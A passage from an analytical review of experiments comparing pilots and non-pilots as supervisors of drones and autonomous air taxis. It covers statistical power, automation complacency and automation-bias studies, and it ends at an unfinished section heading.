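If pilots do well mainly because they have practised steering, people who have practised it in other ways should do well too. Williams describes an early test of this, which Fogel and colleagues ran in 1973. Navy attack pilots with extensive experience of combat aircraft, hobbyists who flew radio-controlled models, and people with neither kind of experience flew a simulated strike drone with a joystick. The navy pilots scored best, but both other groups improved significantly from session to session. Fogel and colleagues proposed that many relatively untrained people who met some minimum selection standard could reach the necessary skill after a short simulator course.

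That was a hypothesis about the non-pilots' later progress, and the experiment did not continue until they caught up. *Putting the Pilot in the RPAs* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2010) reported that when the US Air Force later trained officers without flying experience as drone pilots, its trial showed that they needed more actual flying time.

In 2009 McKinley, McIntire and Funke compared video game players, pilots and a control group for the Air Force Research Laboratory. The players and the pilots did not differ significantly, and both groups beat the control group at controlling and landing the aircraft. This could be because the tasks depended on quick, accurate responses to a screen, which people can practise by flying or by gaming, or because people with good coordination are more likely to take up both activities.

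The lack of a significant difference does not prove that the players were as good as the pilots, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. With ten people in each of two groups, for example, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.3 standard deviations or larger, which is very large. The control group's poorer results are more informative because they show that the tasks could at least separate people with relevant practice from people without it.

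Other studies of gaming provide less evidence about the value of flying experience. *Situational Awareness While Flying a UAV* set out to compare pilots who play video games with pilots who do not, and predicted that the players would be more aware of a simulated drone's surroundings. Because everyone in the comparison was a pilot, it could show whether gaming helps people who already have flying experience, but not whether it can replace that experience. SpaceWar's *Do video game players make the best unmanned pilots* describes a comparison of players and professional pilots that measured confidence in decisions rather than steering.

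*Comparative Study to Determine Which Candidates Make the Best Potential UAV Operator*, a study at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in the United States, used a real quadcopter (a small drone with four rotors). Participants reported their experience of flying and gaming. The researchers then tested how delicately they moved the sticks, how well they predicted the drone's response to its surroundings, and whether they could think ahead. Testing these abilities separately is useful because a supervisor without a stick would need only the last two. The published abstract does not include the results, which were left for the final paper.

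Researchers could learn more by following pilots and non-pilots through a whole course to see whether the gap between them closes. Such studies are slow and expensive, and HeliHub (2010) gave this as the reason none had been done when the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory began to study the skills of drone operators. Eight years earlier, however, Schreiber and colleagues had counted the attempts participants needed to reach a standard, but only for a few basic skills.

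### Flying experience and teamwork

Cuevas, Kendrick and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating UAS Operator Characteristics Influencing Mission Success*, assessed more than steering. They recruited 18 men from a university degree in uncrewed aircraft who had all taken or were taking its final simulation course. The men worked in pairs, with one as the pilot and the other operating the camera and other sensors. Each pair flew to a harbour, found and identified a ship, and returned to base, dealing with an emergency such as an oil leak or engine failure on the way. Trained observers scored the crews against a checklist of useful behaviour. The researchers excluded one crew because of missing data, leaving 16 men in eight crews.

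This experiment comes closer than the others to a fair test of a licence requirement, because the participants who had never flown a crewed aircraft had still trained for the job. Participants with more flying experience tended to score higher for crew resource management, which includes delegating tasks, resolving conflicts and asking for clarification. The correlation was 0.557, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Cuevas and colleagues expected this, since pilots learn crew resource management in flight training.

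They reported eight significant correlations in all. They used one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction and so make significance easier to reach. The last column doubles their p-values to show what the more usual two-tailed test would give. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no relationship, and researchers normally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

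| Experience | Behaviour on the checklist | Correlation | One-tailed p | Two-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has flown crewed aircraft | Crew resource management | 0.557 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| Hours in crewed aircraft | Crew resource management | 0.542 | 0.0185 | 0.037 |
| Pilot ratings or certificates | Crew resource management | 0.473 | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| Hours of free practice in the drone simulator | Task management | −0.509 | 0.022 | 0.044 |
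| Number of teams worked in | Task management | 0.471 | 0.0325 | 0.065 |
| Number of teams worked in | Problem solving | 0.471 | 0.033 | 0.066 |
| Share of time spent on teamwork | Problem solving | 0.465 | 0.035 | 0.070 |
| First-person shooter games | Spatial orientation | 0.503 | 0.0235 | 0.047 |

Only half of these results would be significant on a two-tailed test. One of those is the negative correlation with simulator practice, which went against the prediction and so should not have counted as significant on a one-tailed test. The result for holding pilot ratings or certificates, the measure closest to a licence, would no longer be significant.

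The number of tests is a bigger problem. The questionnaire produced at least 12 measures of experience, and the paper gives scores for six kinds of behaviour. If Cuevas and colleagues tested every pair, they calculated at least 72 correlations, and three or four would probably have been significant by chance. They listed only the significant ones.

The sample was also very small. Even if the 16 people are counted as separate cases, the 95% confidence interval for the main correlation runs from about 0.08 to 0.82, so the true relationship could be trivial or very strong. But two members of the same crew are not independent evidence of its teamwork. The same correlation across eight independent crews would have a two-tailed p-value of about 0.15. Cuevas and colleagues called their conclusions tentative and said that further research was needed to test whether the experience caused the better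 performance.

If the relationship is real, it is a clearer reason to teach crew resource management than to require a pilot licence. Flying experience had no reported link with problem solving, where the crews most needed help. They earned an average of only 28% of the available marks for it.

### When there is no stick

McCarley and Wickens noticed that Schreiber and colleagues' results seemed to conflict with Barnes and colleagues' view that the Hunter's console operators did not need to be rated pilots. They suggested that the results differed because the Predator had a stick and rudder like those of a crewed aircraft, whereas Hunter operators selected flight parameters with knobs and left the steering to the automation. The value of flying experience may therefore depend on how closely the drone's controls resemble those of an aircraft the person has flown. Wisk's supervisors will have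 fewer commands to give, so their controls will resemble the Predator's even less than the Hunter's did.

Fogel and colleagues compared a joystick that moved the control surfaces directly with one that commanded bank and pitch angles. People controlled the aircraft better with the second, whatever their flying experience. Having software fly the whole route is a much bigger change, and it removes the task on which pilots had their clearest advantage.

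Some piloting skills besides steering, such as scanning instruments, could still be useful to a supervisor. McCarley and Wickens summarise a 2004 experiment in which Tvaryanas tracked the eye movements of five instrument-rated pilots as they flew a simulated Predator. The pilots could not hear or feel the engine, so they had reason to check its gauge more often than they would in a cockpit, but they did not appear to. This casts some doubt on the idea that instrument training teaches pilots to make up for missing sensations. However, the comparison was with earlier studies of crewed aircraft, and the experiment included no non-pilots.

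The reconnaissance missions are the best sign that flying experience might help with more than handling the aircraft, because they required planning as well as steering. But participants did both at once, and a person who steers badly can lose the target even with a good plan. Researchers can measure planning alone only if software flies the aircraft.

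## Simulator experiments in which the aircraft flies itself

When software flies the route, researchers can test the supervisor's remaining tasks, which are noticing problems and deciding what to do about them. Three published experiments have compared pilots with non-pilots on such tasks. None found that pilots were significantly better supervisors overall, but the two main experiments had only 15 or 16 people in each group, which limits the strength of this evidence.

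### Catching failures on a 40-minute flight

In a later report for the FAA, *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience*, Williams (2012) tested 16 people who held at least a private pilot certificate and 16 who had never flown. The pilots had between 73 and 3,000 flying hours, with a median of 265. Nobody in either group had operated a drone. Each person took charge of a simulated Cessna 172, a common light aircraft, for a 60-mile flight of about 40 minutes.

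Half of each group had automatic control, in which the aircraft followed its waypoints and the participant only watched. The other half had what Williams called manual control, though they only clicked on-screen buttons to set the autopilot's heading and altitude. Half of the participants also heard engine noise and a beeping alarm. This made eight combinations of experience, control and sound, with four people in each.

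During the flight, Williams introduced four failures, each affecting either the engine or the heading control. When the engine speed fell below 2,000 revolutions per minute, or the aircraft drifted 10 degrees from its ordered heading, the number on the display turned red and the participant had to press a recovery button below it. Participants also had to call out any aircraft that came within five miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, and to say which direction their starting point was in. Williams expected pilots to be better at judging direction and, because they learn to scan instruments, at spotting failures when there was no sound.

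| Task | Pilots | Non-pilots | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the route, automatic control | Software did this | Software did this | No |
| Keeping to the route, manual control | More accurate | Less accurate | Yes, on the first two legs |
| Responding to an engine failure within 5 seconds | No separate figure | No separate figure | No |
| Reacting to a heading failure before the warning, without sound | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 | Yes, in a test across four groups |
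| Reacting to a heading failure before the warning, with sound | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | Part of the same test |
| Missing nearby traffic | 1 of 16 | 1 of 16 | No |
| Judging the direction of the starting point | Generally accurate | Generally accurate | No |

Pilots and non-pilots differed most clearly in keeping to the route under manual control. The aircraft started the flight pointing about 3 degrees too far left, and without a correction it would miss the next waypoint by 0.8 miles. Every pilot corrected the heading, but several non-pilots did not. On the second leg, several non-pilots again let the aircraft drift. Under automatic control this difference disappeared, because the software made the corrections.

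This result could still matter for supervisors, because correcting the heading took only a mouse click and no handling skill. Williams found it hard to believe that only the pilots had noticed the drift. The two groups may have differed in whether they thought a small error was worth fixing. A simpler explanation is that some of the non-pilots may have thought their whole job was to answer the display, which prompted participants for a new heading at each waypoint. The non-pilots had practised on only one short flight with a single turn. If they did misunderstand the job, one more sentence in the briefing might have removed the difference, and a company would train its supervisors for much longer than the experiment did.

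Pilots under manual control zoomed the map in and out more than anyone else, usually to follow the route more precisely. One of them, following the route closely, had zoomed in to a range of one mile and so did not see another aircraft come within five miles. The non-pilot who missed an aircraft had it on the screen but was apparently looking at something else.

### The three pilots who acted early

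The best experimental evidence that flying experience helps people catch an automation failure is that three pilots pressed the recovery button before the heading warning. Williams had predicted a result like this, and it was statistically significant (p = 0.019). But there are several reasons to doubt that it would apply to remote supervisors.

Williams used a chi-square test, which is unreliable when the expected numbers are very small. Statisticians usually want an expected number of at least five, but if experience and sound made no difference, each group of eight would have averaged 0.75 early responses. The most relevant comparison is between the eight pilots and the eight non-pilots who had no sound. If three of those 16 people would have responded early whatever their background, all three would be in the same group by chance one time in five (p = 0.20 on an exact test).

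Williams also does not report which control mode the three pilots used. Four of the eight had manual control, so all three could have been setting the headings themselves. Williams suggested that people who set the headings themselves paid more attention to them and so noticed sooner when the heading drifted. If all three pilots were doing this, the result would provide little evidence about pilots who only watch. It would be much stronger evidence for requiring pilots if all three had automatic control.

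The timing of the button presses also doesn't reliably show when people noticed the failure, because some in both groups clearly noticed the drift but waited for the warning with the cursor over the recovery button. Waiting was reasonable, since they knew from their instructions when the warning would appear. The three pilots were more willing to act without it. In a real aircraft, that could save seconds, or it could interrupt software that was already dealing with the problem. No pilot acted early when there was an audible alarm, and a working ground station would probably have one.

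The engine-failure results also do not show that pilots and non-pilots respond equally well. Without sound, four of the 16 participants took more than five seconds to respond, while nobody did with sound. Williams found no significant effect of flying experience, but with only four slow participants, the kind of test Williams used would have given a significant result only if all four had come from the same group.

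The task was also too simple to test much of a supervisor's job. Participants recovered from every failure by pressing one button, so they never had to work out what was wrong or choose between landing sites. Williams concluded that the differences between the groups might come from flight training or something else, such as personality. People who like to correct small errors may be more likely to become pilots. The groups also differed in sex, with 12 men among the 16 pilots and seven among the non-pilots.

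### Making decisions on a cargo flight

Williams tested whether people notice failures but gave them almost nothing to decide. Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues (2017) tested their participants' decisions instead, in *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators' accuracy and confidence of decisions*. They recruited 15 professional pilots (airline pilots, military pilots or instructors), 15 private pilots, 15 video game players and a control group of 15 people who neither flew nor played.

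Participants read a briefing on the aircraft and its procedures, practised on a short flight, and then watched a 33-minute video of an uncrewed cargo flight from Liverpool to Blackpool. The screen showed a forward camera view, a moving map, the six basic flight instruments, and a panel showing information such as remaining fuel. The video stopped 21 times, for one low-danger, one medium-danger and one high-danger event in each phase of the flight from taxiing to landing. At each stop, participants had 45 seconds to choose one of three responses and rate their confidence in it from 1 to 10. The options always included leaving control to the software and taking over to fly by hand.

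| Group | Average age | Correct answers out of 21 | Correct on the 7 most dangerous events | Total confidence out of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 39 | 13.5 | 4.1 | 147 |
| Video game players | 22 | 14.8 | 4.1 | 173 |
| Private pilots | 45 | 15.2 | 4.3 | 159 |
| Professional pilots | 46 | 15.7 | 4.7 | 180 |

Someone who guessed every time would get about seven answers right, so all four groups understood much of what they saw. Scores rose with flying experience, but the differences between the groups were not significant (p = 0.24). The test statistic printed in the paper does not match this p-value, but recalculating from the table of scores gives the same p-value.

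The professional pilots answered 75% of the questions correctly and the controls 64%. This gap of about 10 percentage points is as large as the one in the starting case of the earlier accident calculation, in which pilots had half as many accidents as non-pilots. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 22 percentage points, so the result is consistent with professional pilots having either no advantage over untrained people or a very large one. The video game players scored only 0.4 answers below the private pilots, with similar uncertainty.

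Confidence did differ significantly between the groups. Professional pilots and video game players were both more confident than the controls, and press coverage of the study, including SpaceWar's article, focused on this result. But confidence is a poor measure of accuracy, since the private pilots were less confident than the video game players yet scored slightly higher.

Wheatcroft and colleagues concluded that video game players could be a useful source of drone operators, partly because they seemed least likely to be overconfident. On the most dangerous events, the correlation between a person's confidence in each answer and whether it was right averaged 0.27 for the players, 0.09 for the private pilots, 0.04 for the professionals and −0.10 for the controls. These figures are very uncertain because each person's correlation came from only seven answers. The groups did not differ significantly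 on this measure either, so the evidence that players judge their own accuracy better is no stronger than the evidence that pilots are more accurate.

The paper also reports that people were far more confident when they left control to the software than when they took over, and suggests that this may be a sign of automation bias. This seems to be a mistake, because the paper compares total confidence scores for different numbers of decisions. Across the seven decisions on low-danger events, the professionals' ratings, each out of 10, added up to an average of 43.6 for automatic choices and 19.2 for manual ones. The first total requires more than four ratings and the second more than one, so about five decisions must have counted as automatic and two as manual. With that split, confidence per decision across all the groups was about 7.8 for automatic choices and 8.6 for manual ones. On the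 most dangerous events, the two were almost equal.

The personality tests help with the question Williams left open. Professional pilots scored significantly lower than the controls on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and easily upset. Across all 60 participants, those with lower neuroticism were more confident, so some of the professionals' confidence may be a selection effect. But none of the personality measures correlated significantly with accuracy, so the experiment gives no evidence that personality explains the pilots' slightly higher accuracy.

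### What the video left out

Participants knew when a decision was needed because the video stopped, and they had a list of possible actions. A remote supervisor has to notice the event, think of the options and decide how urgent it is, perhaps while another aircraft also needs attention. If flying experience mainly helps people notice trouble, this experiment would not have detected the benefit. The flight was also a recording, so a bad choice could not make the next problem worse.

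The video game players were on average more than 20 years younger than the pilots, which makes the comparison between them hard to interpret. Young people recruited through a university may be used to timed tests and busy screens, which could have raised their scores. Older participants have had more time to learn from experience outside aviation. The controls were closer to the pilots in age, and the largest gap in accuracy was between the controls and the professionals.

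Two experts in flying drones confirmed the best answers and agreed on all 21 questions. Their agreement suggests that the questions were clear to specialists, but it does not show that the chosen answers would lead to the fewest accidents. If the experts had learned to think as pilots do, their answers may have favoured the pilots. Clear questions could also have hidden a real advantage for the pilots, since good judgement matters most when experts would disagree.

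The non-pilots had only a written briefing and one short practice flight, so the experiment compared pilots with beginners rather than with trained supervisors. However, the pilots were also new to this control station and might have gained as much from proper training as the non-pilots would.

### Pilots, air traffic controllers and human factors specialists

Wheatcroft and colleagues suggested that future studies should include air traffic controllers, who are used to dealing with several aircraft at once. Reynolds (2009) had already compared pilots, controllers and a third group on a drone simulator in a master's thesis at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*. Liu, Reynolds and colleagues (2013) published the results in a journal.

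The experiment also compared two ways of sharing decisions with software. In management by consent, the software proposes an action and waits for the person to approve it. In management by exception, the software acts unless the person stops it. Wisk's design has elements of both, since the supervisor approves each take-off but the aircraft can start an emergency landing without approval. Flying experience might matter more under one arrangement than the other. For example, a pilot might be quicker to veto a bad decision before the software carries it out.

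Liu and colleagues found no significant differences in performance, workload or awareness of the situation between the three groups or between the two ways of sharing decisions. The effect of experience also did not depend significantly on how the software shared decisions. Reynolds describes the third group, who were neither pilots nor controllers, as coming from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. They may therefore have known more about automation than most job applicants would, which makes the result more relevant to whether other expertise can replace flying experience than to whether anyone could do the job.

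### Studies since 2020

No study published since 2020 appears to have compared pilots with non-pilots as supervisors of several aircraft or of an air taxi. Researchers have mostly asked how many aircraft one person can watch and what the screens should show. For example, in January 2026 Brinkmann reported on work by NASA and the Florida Institute of Technology which suggested that supervising more than four aircraft would be difficult. That work did not separate its results by flying background.

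In the simulations that Wisk ran with NASA, the supervisors were Wisk's own staff. Brinkmann reported that a supervisor sometimes had to handle more than one emergency at once. According to Wisk (2026), the researchers measured response times, workload and situational awareness during both normal flights and emergencies. These are the right measurements for comparing pilots with non-pilots, but the published results include no such comparison. Wisk and NASA could make one by running the same scenarios with a group of pilots and a group of non-pilots who had all taken the same company course.

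Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes research in which pilots successfully supervised four autonomous firefighting aircraft. In *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024) studied a non-pilot working with an automated pilot on a simulated maritime surveillance flight. The tasks in these two studies were too different to show whether the pilots or the non-pilots did better.

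*FleetScape* (2026) comes slightly closer to comparing supervisors with and without licences, because its tests of a new display for supervising drone fleets included both licensed and unlicensed drone pilots. But the main study was designed to evaluate the display, and it is far too small to show whether a licence makes a difference. Only six people took part, and the one without a licence had flown drones for eight years.

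### How many people would a fair test need?

How much a finding of no significant difference means depends mainly on the size of the experiment. Suppose each participant faces one emergency and either handles it successfully or fails. If pilots succeed at rate p₁ and non-pilots at rate p₂, researchers need approximately this many people:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

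The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. Because of the last part, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it.

The earlier figure of about 200 per group assumes success rates of 90% and 80%, which give 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or about 196.

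| Pilots' success | Non-pilots' success | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 29 |
| 90% | 70% | 59 |
| 90% | 80% | 197 |
| 90% | 85% | 683 |
| 90% | 88% | About 3,800 |

If pilots had a 90% success rate and non-pilots 80%, non-pilots would fail twice as often. Yet about 88% of experiments with 16 people in each group, as in Williams's, would find no significant difference. If the groups were equal, about 95% would find none. Because finding no significant difference is almost as likely in either case, it is hardly any evidence that the groups are equal.

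AVweb's *Study Finds Collegiate Pilots Neutral on UAS Autonomy* describes a survey of student pilots about flying near uncrewed aircraft. Their responses did not differ significantly between remotely piloted and fully autonomous aircraft. The researcher called the result inconclusive, partly because the sample was too small for some of the comparisons.

Researchers need fewer participants if each one faces many events. In Wheatcroft and colleagues' experiment, each participant answered 21 questions, and scores within a group typically varied by about three answers. With that much variation, about 33 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 10 percentage points. The experiment had 15 per group, so its chance of detecting such a gap between any two groups was slightly less than half. It was still much more informative than an experiment with a single emergency per person.

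A regulator that wanted to drop the licence requirement would need a different kind of test, one that could show non-pilots were not much worse than pilots. It could decide how large a gap it would accept, such as five percentage points, and then check whether the evidence rules out a larger one. If both groups really succeeded 90% of the time and each person faced one emergency, researchers would need about 565 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of more than five points with a 95% confidence interval. Giving each person several emergencies would again reduce the number of people needed.

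However, packing many events into a short session changes the job. Williams's participants had four failures in 40 minutes, and Wheatcroft and colleagues' had to make a decision roughly every 90 seconds. People who expect trouble that often have good reason to stay alert. A remote supervisor may watch thousands of uneventful flights before the first serious failure, and after months with nothing to do, flying experience could matter more or less than it did in these experiments.

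## Whether flying experience protects against complacency

Anyone who watches reliable software for months may start to check it less. Supporters of a licence can argue that pilots resist this better than other people, because flight training teaches them to keep checking their instruments. Experiments have found complacency and automation bias in pilots too, but hardly any tested pilots and non-pilots on the same task, so it is unclear whether pilots are less prone to either.

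### How researchers measure complacency

In the standard experiment, a person does several tasks at once on a computer while software does another, usually watching for malfunctions. The researchers make the software miss some malfunctions and count how many of those the person catches. If the software catches 90 of 100 malfunctions, the person's score depends only on the other ten.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Across two experiments, 40 people took part in four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while software monitored the aircraft's systems. For some people, the software caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, while for others the share switched between low and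 high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose software had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people whose software varied. The constant group included people with poor software, so people may relax because a system is predictable as well as because it is good.

The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and people caught the failures very efficiently whether or not the software's reliability varied. This may be why Williams found no sign of complacency in people who only had to watch one aircraft. A remote supervisor with three aircraft, a radio and the weather to follow has much more to attend to. A regulator could therefore reduce complacency by limiting the number of aircraft or the other duties, whether or not the supervisor is a pilot.

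A person can miss a failure without being complacent, because people miss some malfunctions even when they do all the monitoring themselves, and it is sensible to spend less time checking a system that rarely fails. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka accounted for the malfunctions people miss without automation by giving half of 80 students no automated aid.

The students followed a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a waypoint on a map. They had to respond to 100 events over eight flights of just over eight minutes each. The aid announced events and gave instructions for responding, but it failed to report six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

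| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |
| Correct responses to the 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not report | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |

An omission error is missing a problem that the aid did not report, and a commission error is following a wrong instruction from the aid. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unreported events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. (Skitka's discussion gives a figure that implies 35%, but the averages support 41%.) Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen, and only one student followed none.

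The aid still improved the students' total score. With it, they gave about 11 more correct responses when it was right and about six fewer when it was wrong. For an aircraft, the aid would be worthwhile only if the events it causes people to miss are no more dangerous than the ones it helps them catch.

### Pilots make the same kinds of error

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights that allowed for both omission and commission errors, and some made these errors despite their training and experience with automated aircraft.

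Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that virtually all the pilots in one study shut down an engine in response to a false fire alert, even though researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of an engine fire.

Shutting down the engine may not have been as careless as it looks. A pilot who has another working engine loses fairly little by shutting one down, and could lose the aircraft by ignoring a real fire. Instructors also drill pilots to act quickly on fire warnings. But if the other five indicators all show a healthy engine, a fire is much less likely, so a pilot who has time should check them. A drilled response might do more harm from a remote supervisor than from an airliner pilot, since ordering an air taxi to land immediately because of a false battery warning could put passengers down somewhere hazardous.

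Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. For instance, a pilot might recall that a temperature gauge had confirmed the fire when it had shown nothing unusual. Interviews in which pilots describe how carefully they check the automation may therefore be unreliable. To find out what someone checked, researchers need to record their eye movements or what they opened on the screen.

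Evidence from airlines also suggests that experience does not make crews immune to complacency. The CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, reviewed incident reports from 2002 and 2003 and interviewed training departments and inspectors. It found much evidence that crews were becoming dependent on automation, and concluded that the automation's high reliability made monitoring harder. Wheatcroft and colleagues cite an earlier accident, in which Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 crashed in the Florida Everglades because its crew did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and did not monitor their altitude properly.

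None of this evidence includes a matching group of non-pilots. The crews in those incidents may have become dependent on automation, but people without their training might have become more dependent. It also isn't fair to compare the pilots who obeyed the fire alert with the students who followed 65% of wrong instructions, because pilots have to respond quickly to an engine fire, whereas the students were only pressing buttons for gauges and waypoints.

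### Do pilots rely on automation more than novices?

In the most direct comparison, Riley, Lyall and Wiener found in 1993 that pilots relied on automation more than novices did, according to Wheatcroft and colleagues. If pilots carry this habit into a ground station, they could be slower to question the software than someone who has never used an autopilot.

However, people can rely on automation without being complacent. Someone who leaves the autopilot on and watches it closely relies on it heavily, but would still catch a failure. Wheatcroft and colleagues also cite work by Lee and See in which people who trusted automation more were better at detecting its failures. Pilots may rely on automation because they have learned when to trust it. Riley and colleagues' result counts against pilots only if they kept relying on the automation when it was wrong.

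However, Wheatcroft and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Sanchez, Rogers and colleagues which suggests that people with more expertise are less likely to rely on automation. Both findings could be right, because people tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. An expert in a manual task has good reason to be self-confident and may prefer to do it by hand. An airline pilot is skilled at flying by hand but also has years of evidence that the autopilot works. Whether self-confidence or trust in the automation has more influence probably depends on the task.

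A remote supervisor's self-confidence would affect different decisions, such as whether to believe the software's estimate of an aircraft's remaining range. A pilot who is confident in their own judgment of the weather might overrule a bad estimate or a good one, and neither comparison shows which would happen more often.

### What the main review concluded about experts

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias. They concluded that both occur in experts as well as novices, that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. They argued that both problems depend largely on attention. If they are right, pilots are vulnerable however much they know about flying, because their attention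 is limited like everyone else's.

This is strong evidence that a pilot licence does not guarantee protection against complacency, but it does not show that experts and novices are equally affected. If non-pilots missed 40% of automation failures and pilots missed 20%, both groups would be vulnerable, but pilots would miss half as many. The earlier accident calculation depends on the size of this difference, which cannot be worked out from the finding that both groups are vulnerable.

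The finding about practice means that people do not stop being complacent just by spending longer on the task, which suggests that more hours of watching an autopilot would not cure the problem. A course that changes what people check and when might still help.

More recent research on pilots has not settled the comparison. Bender et al. (2025) still count both over-relying on automation and neglecting to use it as ways pilots misuse it. They list workload, trust, self-confidence, the automation's reliability and possibly age among the influences on a pilot's choice. If age does matter, a gap in reliance between Wheatcroft and colleagues' pilots and video game players might be due entirely to the large age difference between the groups, not to flying.

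### Would scanning and cross-checking help?

Pilots learn to scan the instruments in a regular pattern and compare one reading with another. If the altimeter shows a descent, for example, the airspeed and the vertical speed indicator should agree with it. This habit is the best reason to expect pilots to be less complacent, because it counters the tendency to wait for an alarm. It may have helped the three pilots in Williams's experiment who reacted to a heading failure before the warning, although that result is open to serious doubt.

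A person may follow a wrong instruction from the computer because they don't check the other instruments. They may also check them but explain away the contradiction because they believe the computer knows better, or look straight at a gauge without taking in what it shows. A habit of scanning the instruments helps most with the failure to check. It helps much less when someone trusts the alert over the gauges, and it may even hide a failure to take in a reading, since the pilot's eyes are moving as they should.

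The fire alert is a difficult case for the argument that scanning protects pilots from complacency. The pilots had recently been reminded what to compare, which should have made cross-checking easier than on an ordinary flight, but they still obeyed the alert. Their scanning might have helped more with a slow drift in altitude, when there is no alarm and nothing urgent to do.

A supervisor also has to scan the screen differently from the way a pilot scans a cockpit. A light aircraft has six basic flight instruments, all for one aircraft, and a pilot looks at them in an order learned over many hours. A supervisor of three aircraft has to divide their time between them, and may have to open a separate page to see a battery temperature. Tvaryanas's eye-tracking experiment suggested that pilots may not adapt their scan automatically, so anyone taking the job would have to learn a new one.

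Cross-checking also requires evidence from a different source than the software's advice. Skitka's students could always find the correct readings on the gauges. In an air taxi, however, the battery reading and the battery warning might come from one sensor. If that sensor fails, the two will agree and both be wrong, and the supervisor could not discover the fault by scanning the display. Designers can help both pilots and non-pilots by showing a second, independent measurement.

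### Does being accountable make people check more?

A licence might reduce complacency even if flying skill does not, because supervisors who could lose their licence have a personal reason to be careful. Mosier and colleagues tested something similar by making some of their pilots more accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors.

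The second result comes from an analysis done after the experiment, and it doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more. Professional pilots may also already feel so responsible that an experimenter can do little to increase that feeling. Wheatcroft and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which greater accountability did reduce automation bias, so the effect may depend on who takes part and what they are accountable for.

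If accountability does help, a regulator can create it by requiring a remote pilot licence, without requiring flying hours. Company qualification could also create it, since an employer can discipline or dismiss a careless supervisor. However, an employer may care more about unnecessary diversions than missed checks.

### Training people to expect failures

In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether training could reduce these errors in students. The 144 students formed 48 one-person crews and 48 two-person crews. Some crews heard the usual instruction that they could check the aid's output, while others heard that they must check it. A third group also heard that they must check it, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

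Crews instructed as usual followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those told they must check followed 3.31, and those who had learned about the errors followed 2.59. The "Verify" prompt made no significant difference. Neither did a second crew member, so a company that plans to have one person back up another may be wrong to assume that two people will catch what one would miss.

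The training effect in Skitka's study is weaker than the reported F statistic of 12.80 implies. This statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. Recalculating it from the averages and standard deviations, with the crews divided equally between the three kinds of training, gives about 3.8 (p ≈ 0.03). On this calculation, crews who learned about the errors still did better than crews given the usual instructions, but their lead over crews ordered to check could easily be due to chance.

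The training also had no significant effect on omission errors. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not report, and nothing Skitka tried changed this. This is a serious limitation for remote supervision, where the software may fail to report a problem that needs a human. Teaching someone to question an instruction is easier than teaching them to notice a missing one, because an instruction prompts them to check.

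Exposure to failures is more promising. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored better when the software's reliability kept changing. A failure also changes how people later use an aid more than a run of correct advice does. In Skitka's first experiment, students who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka's discussion reverses this, as if the students who trusted the aid most made the fewest errors, but the variable in the table is the estimated share of wrong instructions. The students who checked more may also have noticed more of the aid's mistakes, so their scepticism may not have caused their better performance.

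A company could apply this by using a simulator to expose trainees to failures of the real software, including some that the software does not report. The students in Skitka's second experiment made fewer commission errors after only brief training, so people do not need a pilot licence to benefit. There is less evidence on whether pilots and non-pilots benefit equally. Parasuraman's research group reported that both did better at flight-related tasks with adaptive automation, which shifts work between the person and the software as conditions change. In 2001, Galster and Parasuraman evaluated ways to counter complacency in instrument-rated pilots. A fair test for remote supervision would give both groups the same exposure to failures and compare how many new ones each group catches some months later.

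Bhana (2010), in *Trust but Verify*, reports that experienced airline pilots have developed strategies against complacency. That favours hiring them, and perhaps having them design the training so that others can copy their methods. It is a weaker argument for requiring a licence, because the pilots developed these strategies over years of working with airline automation, and someone with a new commercial licence lacks that experience.

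### From an hour in the laboratory to years at work

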